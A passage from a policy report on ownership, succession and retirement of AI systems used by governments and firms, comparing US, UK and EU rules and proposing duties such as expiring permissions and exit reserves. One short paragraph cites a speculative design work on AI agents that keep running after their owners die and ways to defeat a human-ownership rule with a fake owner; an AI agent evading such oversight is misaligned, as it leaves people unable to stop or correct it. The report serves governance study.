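Agencies did stop some systems. The Labor Department told FedScoop that it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet requirements. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses and moved four others back to development or retired them. The State Department's new inventory listed one high-impact pilot as retired, although a spokesperson said the department had not decommissioned any AI.

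Other agencies reclassified their systems. The Energy Department relabeled two uses of Microsoft's Copilot at one of its laboratories as not high-impact, which exempted them from the practices. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. These changes may have been correct, since an office assistant isn't normally the main basis for a decision about someone's rights. But relabeling a system takes much less work than testing or replacing it. In the 2025 inventory, FedScoop found 110 uses that agencies had decided were not high-impact, even though they fell into a category OMB presumes to be high-impact.

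NASA said its only high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its own inventory showed unfinished monitoring and no completed independent review. The departments of Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had not published updates when FedScoop wrote. The deadline led to a few retirements and a lot of paperwork. Those retirements are some of the only public evidence that a rule can make agencies switch off AI they might otherwise have kept, though they don't show whether any agency had planned the shutdown well.

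### American bank guidance since April 2026

Banks have managed the risks of statistical models for much longer than most agencies have used AI. For 15 years, the main American text was SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). Many descriptions of AI governance still cite it, but the three federal banking regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text dropped or loosened several provisions that matter at the end of a model's life.

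| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Models in the inventory | In use, in development or recently retired | In use or in development |
| Regular review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Loss of a vendor | Contingency plan | Not mentioned |
| Generative AI and AI agents | No specific exclusion | Excluded |

IBM, which sells software for managing models, also contrasts the older guidance, which covered vendors in detail, including contingency planning, with the shorter 2026 version. Banks are still expected to understand and monitor the models they buy, which would help them notice a failing vendor model but not replace it.

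The new guidance also excludes software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. Michigan's MiDAS used logic trees to identify fraud, so a bank with a similar program might not count it as a model. Under the guidance, a bank should identify the people responsible for key activities "from development through validation and ongoing monitoring", but that list does not include retirement or a successor.

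Regulators expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew its own handbook on the subject in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC said regulators planned to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents.

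Regulators had good reasons for some of these changes. A small bank gains little from validating a simple model every year, and a long set of expectations can encourage box-ticking. The regulators' 2023 guidance on third-party relationships also covers contingency planning and the end of a supplier's contract, but it too is not enforceable in itself. The Consumer Bankers Association (2026) and three other trade groups were proposing changes in this area in May 2026. A bank now has to combine two texts to plan for the loss of a vendor's model, and neither specifies whom to appoint when the model's owner leaves.

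### UK bank rules

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks' financial soundness, has kept fuller guidance. Its supervisory statement SS1/23 took effect on 17 May 2024 and applies to banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models. The statement sets expectations rather than formal rules, but the PRA can take failures to meet them into account when it supervises a bank.

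Under SS1/23, a bank should make a senior manager responsible for its overall approach to model risk. Each model's owner should make sure that staff monitor its performance and that its inventory entry stays accurate. The inventory should include decommissioned models as well as those in use or development. A bank should also consider applying the same controls to complex rule-based software that strongly affects business decisions, which would give a British bank less reason to overlook a system like MiDAS.

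Separate British rules come unusually close to requiring a handover. When a new senior manager takes over, the bank must take reasonable steps to give them the information they need to do the job. This covers the head of the model-risk framework, but not necessarily the junior manager who looks after one credit model. What happened in the city was more like losing the junior manager.

In a 2024 Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority survey of British financial firms, 84% reported having someone accountable for their AI framework, but 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used, often because another company had built it. The survey covered more kinds of firm than SS1/23 does and relied on firms' own reports, but it suggests that naming a senior person is much easier than making sure someone understands each system.

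### How EU financial firms must prepare to leave a supplier

Of the rules compared here, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) most clearly requires firms to prepare an exit. It has applied since 17 January 2025 to banks, insurers and many other financial firms. A firm that relies on an outside technology service for a "critical or important" function must be able to stop using the service without disrupting its business or harming its customers.

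A bank that sends loan applications to a vendor's hosted AI model needs a documented exit plan if lending decisions are a critical function. The plan must cover the vendor's failure as well as an ordinary end to the contract. The bank must identify an alternative and plan how to move the service and data there, or bring them in-house. Its contract must require the vendor to keep providing the service during a transition period, and must let the bank recover its data in a usable format if the vendor becomes insolvent.

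The bank must review the plan periodically and ensure that it is "sufficiently tested". The regulation does not prescribe a single test, and the effort required depends partly on the firm's size and risks. A supervisor might in some cases accept a meeting in which managers talk through the vendor's collapse, but running old applications through the replacement, much as in the escrow test, would reveal much more. A transition clause helps only if the vendor can still honour it. AllHere's customers would have gained little from a contractual right to six more months of service after most of the company's staff had gone.

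DORA's technical rules also require records that the US federal inventory lacks. A firm must record the owner of each technology asset and, where relevant, the date the supplier's support ends. Most firms must assess the risks of their legacy systems at least once a year. These duties should make it hard for a bank to overlook the end of support for an old model, though its ownership records can go out of date as easily as a city's.

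Evidence on these records is limited. In a 2024 trial before DORA applied, the EU's financial supervisors checked about 1,000 firms' registers of technology contracts, which include a field for whether an exit plan exists. Only 6.5% passed all 116 data-quality checks, but half of the rest failed fewer than five. Many of the errors may have been minor, and firms had time to correct them. The trial tested only whether supervisors could use the data, and there is still no public count of firms that have successfully tried an exit plan.

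### Six months' warning for medical devices

DORA requires customers to prepare, whereas EU medical-device law requires manufacturers to give warning. Since 10 January 2025, a manufacturer that expects to interrupt or end the supply of a device has had to give at least six months' notice if the loss could foreseeably cause serious harm to patients or public health. It must inform its national regulator and the hospitals, health professionals and distributors it supplies directly, and the distributors must pass the warning on.

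Software can be a medical device, so the duty can apply to an AI tool that helps diagnose strokes. Six months would give a hospital time to find another product and run both on the same scans. The manufacturer does not have to find that replacement, pay for it or keep the old tool running afterwards.

The duty doesn't apply in exceptional circumstances, which might include a sudden insolvency. It also concerns supply, so its effect on repairs and updates is less certain. If a company like Second Sight gave six months' notice that it would stop selling an implant, people who already had one might learn little about who would repair it.

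### Support periods under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will give similar but broader protection to buyers of software and connected equipment. It has been in force since December 2024, but most of its duties apply only from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers have had to report serious security incidents and actively exploited weaknesses since 11 September 2026.

From 2027, a manufacturer must normally handle a product's security weaknesses for at least five years, or for its expected lifetime if that is shorter. Before paying, the buyer must be able to see the month and year when this support ends. If the city bought its model under these rules, it would know from the start when it would need a new support arrangement or a replacement. But the support covers security, not accuracy, so the vendor would not have to update the earnings limit.

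A manufacturer that is about to cease operations, and so can no longer meet its duties, must tell the authorities and, as far as possible, its users before it closes. The Act sets no minimum notice period, so a company like AllHere, which wrote to Miami-Dade's schools only after furloughing most of its staff, could still meet the deadline by giving notice the day before it formally closed.

The Act covers installed software and the remote services it needs to work, but generally not services that customers use only through a website. Medical devices have their own rules. Products on the market before December 2027 are mostly exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, so the oldest systems will again have the least protection.

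### The rules compared

The table compares these rules on the four questions. "No" means the rule has no specific requirement on that question, although a careful organisation may still do more.

| Rule and status in December 2026 | Named owner | Successor when the owner leaves | Tested exit plan | Retirement planned and paid for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian AI standard and policy, in effect | Yes, for each use the policy covers | Notice only when the senior official changes | Alternatives considered, no test | Plan required, no budget |
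| NIST framework, voluntary | Roles, not a named person | No | Contingency process for high-risk suppliers, no set test | Procedure, no budget |
| ISO/IEC 42001, voluntary | Roles, not a named person | No | No | Staff and skills documented, no budget |
| US memoranda M-25-21 and M-25-22, in effect | Chief AI officer, and a signature for each high-impact use | Notice only when the chief AI officer changes or the post is vacant | Terms for changing vendors, no test | Must stop non-compliant high-impact AI, no budget |
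| US bank guidance SR 26-2, not enforceable | People responsible for key activities | No | Not for models, though separate guidance covers suppliers | No |
| UK bank statement SS1/23, in effect | A senior manager and model owners | Handover to new senior managers, under separate rules | No specific test of leaving a vendor | Retired models stay in the inventory, no budget |
| DORA, in force | Yes, for each technology asset | No | Yes, for critical or important functions | Support dates and yearly checks of legacy systems, no budget |
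| EU medical-device notice, in force | Not at the hospital | No | No, but normally six months' warning | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act, main duties from December 2027 | Not at the customer | No | No, but a support end date and notice of closure | No |

The most consistent gap in the rules is succession. Several require organisations to name a responsible person, but none clearly requires them to replace the owner of an individual system within a set time, or to stop the system if they can't. The duties to report a change or hand over information cover only senior posts, which organisations are fairly likely to fill anyway, so these duties don't apply when the head of a three-person team leaves.

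None of the existing rules covers funding for a system's end. An agency can write an excellent decommissioning plan under the Australian standard and still have no money to carry it out, or to reopen the decisions that the system got wrong. This may be partly because other laws govern budgets, but AI rule-makers could still ask for a cost estimate.

Many of the duties also depend on an official deciding to retire the system, labelling it high-impact or classifying the function it supports as critical. An orphaned system may have nobody to make these decisions, and most of the rules set no date on which its use must end unless someone renews it.

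## Which ownership and retirement obligations would close the gaps?

Six further duties could fill the gaps in existing rules, especially in succession and funding. Nobody appears to have proposed all six together, but others have proposed or tried parts of them.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* proposes registering an owner for each AI agent and giving the agent only short-lived authority. In GovLoop's *Continuity by Contract*, Rhonda Farrell, a consultant who advises government bodies, proposes exit terms and a practice run. She proposes a checklist for retiring AI systems in GovLoop's *The Missing Conversation*. The right-hand column of the table lists inferences from the failures in Los Angeles, Boston, San Diego and elsewhere.

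| Duty | Who bears it | What others have proposed or tried | What the failures add |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named owner, whose duty passes automatically to a stated senior post | Deployer | An owner on record for each AI agent | The automatic succession |
| Permission to run that expires unless the owner renews it | Deployer | Short-lived authority for agents; expiring security approvals for US federal systems | Expiry for the whole system, with a rule for exceptions |
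| Failure alarms that also reach someone outside the team | Deployer, using counts from the vendor if it hosts the system | Weekly output counts and test cases | The outside recipient |
| An exit plan rehearsed before it is needed | Deployer and vendor | Farrell's practice run; EU rules for financial firms | A rehearsal without the vendor's help |
| Money reserved for retirement and redress | Vendor for retirement, deployer for redress | Bonds for oil and gas wells | The use of such reserves for software |
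| A public register with an end date for each system | Public bodies | Dutch and US registers | The end date |

### A duty that passes to a senior post

The deployer would name a system owner and a senior post, such as the director of benefits. If the owner leaves, changes jobs or goes on long leave, the owner's duties would pass that day to whoever holds the senior post. That person would then have 30 days to appoint a new owner or switch the system off.

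The handover needs to be automatic because even routine steps get missed when staff leave. GAO's *IRS Financial Reporting* (2026) found that the IRS did not consistently remove access to some IT systems for employees on administrative leave. If managers miss a step with an obvious security purpose, they are probably even more likely to forget an obscure model.

This duty might have changed the outcome in English breast screening. When a screening unit questioned the software in 2017, a senior owner of the whole programme could have asked whether the design matched the specification.

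There is little direct evidence that succession rules work. British banks must already hand over information to new senior managers, but there seems to be no published comparison of systems with and without such a rule. The duty takes little of a director's time in a normal year, perhaps a few hours for each departure, but much more after a reorganisation, when one director might inherit 60 systems in a week.

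That director may not have the staff. In October 2026 an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). But an owner only has to be able to answer for the system and stop it, not review every decision. A department that can't spare anyone for this has a good reason to run fewer systems.

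### Permission that expires

A system's permission to run would last for a fixed period, such as a year. To renew it, the owner would confirm that they still have the authority and access to change the system, that its checks are up to date and that someone can repair it. If nobody renewed the permission, the system would stop.

An expiry date takes effect even if everyone forgets about the system. OMB's rules for high-impact AI already call for a plan to discontinue a system that performs poorly, but somebody has to notice the poor performance first. In San Diego, ShotSpotter's sensors remained in place after the contract ended. The city could have required the company to switch them off on the day its permission lapsed.

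For an installed system, the IT department could set the service account to expire on the same date, so the nightly job would fail without a renewal. AI agents often lack an equivalent expiry date. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, found ways to grant and check permissions but almost none to make them expire over time. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests four states for an agent's credentials: registered, active, suspended and retired. A suspended system would keep its records, and a new owner could restart it.

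The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has already let systems keep running after their security authorisations expired. Federal agencies must authorise the security of their major systems and keep each authorisation current. OPM OIG's *Federal Information Security Management Act Audit FY 2014* (2014) found 11 major systems running without valid authorisation. OPM had 47 major systems in total, according to The Washington Times (2015), and its director rejected the inspectors' advice to shut down those without valid authorisation.

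The situation got worse in April 2015, when OPM's chief information officer halted all authorisation work while the agency planned to move its software to a newer environment (FCW, *OPM's IT authorization process a 'material weakness,' IG says*, 2017). By that November, up to 23 major systems lacked a valid authorisation (Dissent, *OPM OIG Audit Finds Significant Problems Remain*, 2015). When the inspectors repeated their advice, OPM answered that it preferred to make its own "risk-based decision" about each system (Fox News, *White House announces new measures to prevent cyberattacks*). In 2017 the inspectors were still reporting harm from the halt.

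These authorisations covered security, not ownership. Their expiry dates still helped auditors find neglected systems, because anyone could count the authorisations that had lapsed. But the systems kept running, because the agency that depended on them also decided whether to enforce the dates. Deadlines can have more effect when systems are expected to stop. FedScoop found that a few agencies paused or retired systems before the April 2026 deadline for high-impact federal AI.

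Renewal takes little time. If each AI use took one working day a year to renew, the IRS would need 126 working days a year for its 126 active uses, or a little over half of one full-time job.

### When stopping does more harm than running

The strongest objection to automatic expiry is that it could stop a system people depend on. According to PBS, OPM's ageing mainframes ran many critical applications, including those that process payments for federal retirees. OPM's director therefore had reason to hesitate before a general shutdown.

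An organisation can decide in advance by comparing two harms. Let *S* be the weekly harm of stopping the system, with the best available substitute in place. Let *F* be the weekly harm the system does if it has a fault that nobody is handling, and *p* the chance that it has such a fault. The organisation should stop the system if

*p* × *F* > *S*

or, put another way, if *p* is greater than *S*/*F*.

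Suppose the hypothetical city would pay an extra $5,000 a week to people who don't qualify if it stopped using its screening model. A faulty model would delay payments to 20 eligible families a week, and the city values the harm to each family at $1,000, or $20,000 a week in total. The city should therefore stop the model if the chance of a fault is above 25% (5,000/20,000). The chance is probably below 25% for a model that passed its checks last month, but almost certainly above it for one that nobody has checked since the benefit rules changed.

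The city should, however, keep the computer that pays the benefit running while it finds an owner. If the computer stops, 40,000 households get no money. If it has a fault, it might underpay one household in 20, or 2,000 households. Even if an underpayment were as bad as no payment, the probability of a fault would have to exceed 40,000/2,000, or 20, to justify stopping the system, and a probability can't be higher than 1. In the meantime, the city should suspend any automatic cuts and debt collection. Michigan could have done the same with MiDAS by suspending its fraud findings and continuing to pay benefits.

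There is often no substitute for an implant. Switching off a retinal implant like Second Sight's would immediately take away the patient's artificial vision, whereas most faults affect only that patient, who can decide with a doctor whether to keep using it. Expiry should therefore stop the company from implanting new devices but leave existing ones working. The company would still owe those patients repairs, which is one reason to reserve money. A fault that could injure the patient, such as overheating, would raise *F* enough to justify switching the implant off.

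A surveillance sensor can do harm even when it works perfectly, because it records people without current permission. The city should add that harm, *N*, to the risk of a fault, *p* × *F*, and stop the sensor if *N* + *p* × *F* > *S*, where *S* is the harm from stopping it. Stopping can do harm because some alerts are useful. At least one that New Bedford's police received after their ShotSpotter contract ended led them to evidence of a real shooting. But residents can still telephone the police, and the department had already decided that the service wasn't worth its price. The city should therefore switch the sensors off by default when the contract ends. If the two sides are still negotiating, the police chief could announce a short extension and take responsibility for it.

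These figures will often be rough guesses, and a department that relies on a system has a reason to exaggerate the harm of stopping it. The owner should write down the estimates and the substitute when the permission begins, and someone outside the department should approve any exception. Each exception also needs an end date, perhaps eight weeks away. By contrast, a Department of Homeland Security directive that took effect in September 2026 lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement, even a prohibition, as Wilkinson (2026) reported in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*. A waiver must be consistent with the law and government-wide policy, but Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that it needs no independent review and never expires.

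### Alarms that reach someone outside the team

An alarm about a system's outputs should go to its owner and to someone who doesn't report to the owner, such as the city's internal auditor or a hospital's patient-safety office. The second recipient would only have to check that somebody had answered the alarm and, if nobody had within five working days, tell the holder of the senior post. They wouldn't need to understand the model to do this.

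If a patient-safety officer had seen a weekly count of the lead-test alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital, they could have asked why the alerts had stopped without knowing anything about the rules behind them. The Mayo Clinic's weekly counts are the best evidence that alarms based on such counts find failures, but they go to the clinic's own staff. Nobody seems to have tested whether also sending them to an outsider gets failures noticed sooner.

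More recipients can also lead everyone to ignore the message, as Knight Capital's staff ignored its automatic emails. The alarm should therefore require a reply, and the outside recipient should get a short list of serious failures rather than every warning. Sending a count takes almost no work once a program produces it, and reading it takes minutes, so even a department with too few staff to review individual decisions could probably manage it. A small clinic with no audit office would find this harder and might need its insurer or a regional health body to receive the alarms.

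### A rehearsal before the exit

Farrell suggests that an agency choose one AI system, export its data and model, and load them somewhere neutral to see whether they work. She also suggests that contracts require open data formats, a deposited copy of the model where feasible, and a fixed period of help with the transition. These ideas are sensible, but she gives no results from such a test. Both articles also promote the work as an opportunity for consulting firms.

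Contracts can spread preparation for the exit over the years before it. The UK government's *Schedule 25 (Exit Management)* (2022) requires a supplier to keep a register of assets, including who owns each one, throughout the contract. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Can you access your outsourced data* gives an invented example of discovering problems at the end instead. A company's old supplier must keep its platform available for six months, but the data files arrive in month five, which leaves the new supplier very little time to deal with any problem in them.

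A one-day rehearsal without AllHere's staff would have shown that nobody at the Los Angeles school district was ready to monitor the chatbot's answers. Before the launch, the district could then have trained people to do so or planned an orderly shutdown.

A rehearsal tends to make an exit plan look better than it is, because while the vendor is still in business its engineers can help whenever something goes wrong. The deployer should therefore exclude them. It should also rehearse the simplest exit, since even a complete escrow deposit may help little without people who can run the system. In the city, caseworkers could screen one day's applications by hand. This rehearsal would take a few days of staff time a year, compared with several weeks for engineers to rebuild the model, and manual screening would work whatever had happened to the vendor.

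### Bonds for oil and gas wells

Oil and gas companies have long had to reserve money for retiring their wells. An old well can leak methane or contaminate groundwater, so its operator must eventually plug it and restore the land. Before drilling on US federal land, the operator gives the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) a bond. The operator can pledge its own money or pay a surety company to promise the money if the operator defaults. It gets the bond back after cleaning up, but if it abandons the well, the government uses the bond to pay for the work.

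The idea is sound, but the bonds have been far too small. Until 2024 a company could cover all its wells in a state with a $25,000 bond, the minimum since 1951. GAO's *Oil and Gas* (2019) found that the average bond in 2018 was $2,122 per well, slightly less than ten years earlier. It also found that 84% of the bonds GAO could link to wells were probably too low. By 2023 the average was about $3,900 per well, some 5% of the estimated $71,000 clean-up cost, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Modernized Oil and Gas Bonding Protects American Taxpayers* (2026). That group campaigns for higher bonds, but its figures come from BLM.

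In 2024 BLM raised the statewide minimum to $500,000. Two years later the government proposed returning it to $25,000, as Stevenson (2026) reported in *Interior announces eased requirements for public lands oil drilling*.

The states have an even larger shortfall. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry’s Slow Death*, an investigation with Capital & Main, found that 15 states held $2.7 billion in bonds against expected costs of $151.3 billion, or less than 2%. The bond total excludes the separate funds, often several million dollars, that some states keep for abandoned wells.

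One company in the investigation, Remnant Oil, acquired several hundred wells in New Mexico that larger companies had drilled decades earlier, and went bankrupt within four years. It and a related company had provided about $1.5 million in bonds for wells that could cost the state $67 million to clean up. Those wells had earned roughly $2 billion over their lifetimes. One well that state records listed as inactive started pumping when reporters visited, and it was leaking enough methane to make the air explosive.

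Sales like those that brought the wells to Remnant are common. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) summarises a study of hundreds of thousands of wells in four states. About 8% of the wells changed operators in a typical year. Five years after a transfer, idle wells were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than wells that had stayed with the same company. The gap was widest for wells that went to small firms. Companies sell their less valuable wells more often, which may explain part of the gap.

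Making companies cover their own risks seems to change how they behave. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studied a 2001 Texas law that required drillers to buy insurance for damage they could not afford to pay for. Violations of water-protection rules fell among small drillers and barely changed among large ones, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Many small drillers produced less, and those with the worst records left the market. But the requirement did not solve the problem of abandoned wells. Texas's bill for cleaning them up reached a record $202 million in 2026, according to *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars as numbers, depths, and costs rise* (Cowan, 2026).

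### What the bonds imply for software

A vendor could pay a small share of each customer's fee into a reserve for returning data, deleting copies and helping with the transition. The history of well bonds suggests that the reserve should grow with the number of customers and with prices. BLM kept a fixed minimum set in 1951 for more than 70 years. The reserve should also build up while the product earns money, since about 30% of the national cost of retiring wells is in states with relatively little production left to pay for it, according to the Ohio River Valley Institute's *Filling the Hole Part II* (2025), which proposes an industry-wide fee. If the vendor sells the product to a weaker company, the reserve should go with it, topped up if necessary.

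The money also has to be kept outside the vendor's accounts, or the vendor's creditors may claim it. Los Angeles had paid AllHere about $3 million. A separate reserve of 2% of that amount would have held $60,000, which could have paid an engineer for several months to return the students' data and document its deletion.

Redress is harder to fund. Regulators can estimate the cost of plugging a well from thousands of earlier jobs, but nobody has comparable figures for AI, and compensating people for harm can cost far more than shutting a system down. Paying €30,000 to each of the roughly 26,000 families in the Dutch benefits scandal would cost €780 million, before compensation for any larger losses. Few software companies could provide a bond of that size. The deployer should therefore pay for redress from its own budget or insurance, because it chose to use the system and owes the duty to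 the people affected.

The reserve can be modest if it is spent on the worst harm first, which matters because a finance director might object to money sitting idle for years. *Costs and Benefits of Decommissioning Orphaned Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) examined about 2,150 federally funded clean-ups, which cost $145 million and brought benefits of between $30 million and $170 million. Cleaning up most of the wells cost more than it was worth, but choosing the most harmful ones would usually have justified the expense. Similarly, a city should compensate families who received wrong decisions before paying to remove every harmless old file.

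### The burden on small vendors

Reserve requirements are hardest on small companies. A start-up with 50 customers that had to deposit $20,000 in cash for each would have $1 million tied up, which might be all the money it had to pay engineers. Large vendors could afford the deposits, so a rule meant to protect customers could leave them with fewer companies to choose from. Boomhower's results suggest that losing the riskiest companies can be good for the public, but new companies aren't necessarily careless.

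A shared fund would cost the start-up less at first than a deposit. According to Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming Fights Biden Rule Some Say Tries To Price Out Oil* (2025), Wyoming created a $45 million fund for drillers because small companies make up about 80% of its registered operators. The state also extends operators credit for bonds, which they repay through a levy over the well's expected life. If the start-up earned $3 million a year, a 2% levy would cost it $60,000 a year, which, unlike a deposit, would not be returned.

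Careful vendors would partly pay for careless ones, so the levy should depend on risk. Kansas lets drillers with no recent violations pay a flat $100 a year instead of a bond, however many wells they have. Seven in eight companies do this, and ProPublica calculates that the state holds less than $13 for each unplugged well. An AI vendor whose model decides who gets benefits should pay more than one whose model sorts office email, and a vendor with a tested exit plan should get a discount.

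### A public register with end dates

Each public body would publish a list of the AI systems that affect decisions about people. Each entry would name the post that owns the system, the vendor, and the date when the permission or the support contract ends, whichever comes first. Companies could give the same information to their regulator without publishing it.

San Diego's list of surveillance technologies omitted ShotSpotter, whose contract had already ended. A register that kept each system listed until someone confirmed its shutdown would have shown ShotSpotter with an expired contract. Any resident or council member could then have asked whether it had been turned off.

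The existing registers are weak evidence for this duty, because they are often incomplete and none shows whether publishing an end date leads anyone to act on it. The dates would at least make neglect easier to see, because without them an outdated list of names can look current.

Some officials would worry that disclosure could help attackers, and GAO withheld the names of the worst legacy systems for that reason. But a city can publish the purpose, owner and end date of its screening model without revealing which server it runs on or what security holes it has.

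### Duties met only on paper

Agencies could meet all six duties with forms that nobody acts on, a risk Frimpong calls "paper compliance". They could also avoid the duties by reclassifying a system so that it no longer counts as high-impact. In August 2026 OPM advised agencies that AI used to support the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category (Alder 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*). The Small Business Administration identified no high-impact uses in its inventory. In September 2026 its inspector general told it to improve its classifications (Bracken 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*).

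The six duties should therefore apply to any system whose output affects decisions about people, whatever its label. A low-risk system could have a one-page exit plan and permission to run for three years, but it would still need an owner and an end date.

Owners can be fictitious too. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a work of speculative design about AI agents that keep running after their owners die, sets out an imaginary standard requiring human ownership and then tries to defeat it. It concludes that the strongest attack is a synthetic human, a fake person who would satisfy the rule. An employer can rule this out by checking its register against the payroll every month, but a real employee may still be an owner in name only.

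An auditor can check whether owners still control their systems by asking them to do something rather than show a document. The auditor could call ten owners a year without warning and ask each to pause a system for ten minutes, at a quiet time and with the substitute ready. An owner who has lost the password or has never heard of the system will fail immediately. The auditor could also send a false alarm and see who replies. Ten such checks might take a week and would be much harder to pass with paperwork than a questionnaire.

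### The city's fifth year, week by week

Suppose the hypothetical city had adopted these duties when it bought its model. It paid $60,000 a year for support and put another 10% of that into a reserve, which held $24,000 when the contract ended after four years. The head of the analysts then renewed the model's permission until the start of week 20 of the fifth year, because she could still switch it off and caseworkers had practised screening applications by hand.

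| Week | What happens | Duty that matters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The departments merge and the head of the analysts leaves. Her duty passes to the director of benefits the same day. | Succession |
| 3 | The director appoints the analyst who moved to the tax office as owner, for one day a week, and restores her access. | Named owner |
| 6 | The council raises the earnings limit. The model starts flagging 36 applications a week instead of 16. | None yet |
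| 7 | The weekly count reaches the new owner and the city's auditor, who asks for an explanation. | Outside alarm |
| 8 | The owner finds the old limit in the model and switches it off on Monday. Caseworkers screen by hand. | Stop rule and rehearsed exit |
| 9 | Staff finish reviewing the 72 applications flagged since the change and pay the families who qualify. | Named owner |
| 12 | The city refunds late fees and checks whether other offices copied the wrong flags. | Reserved money |
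| 20 | The permission lapses. Staff archive the records, delete the nightly job and its service account, and mark the model as retired. | Expiry and register |

The model wrongly delays 40 families, 20 a week for two weeks. The bus driver, who applied in week 6, gets her money in week 9, after about three weeks instead of six. The reserve covers $4,000 in late fees, $6,000 in overtime and $5,000 for the clean-up, which leaves $9,000.

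If both recipients had ignored the alarm, the model would have kept flagging families under the old limit until its permission lapsed in week 20, delaying 280 of them. If the director had appointed nobody in the first 30 days, the model would have stopped in week 5, before the council changed the limit. The bus driver would have had her money on time, but the city would have paid about $5,000 a week to people who didn't qualify until it found another way to screen for them.
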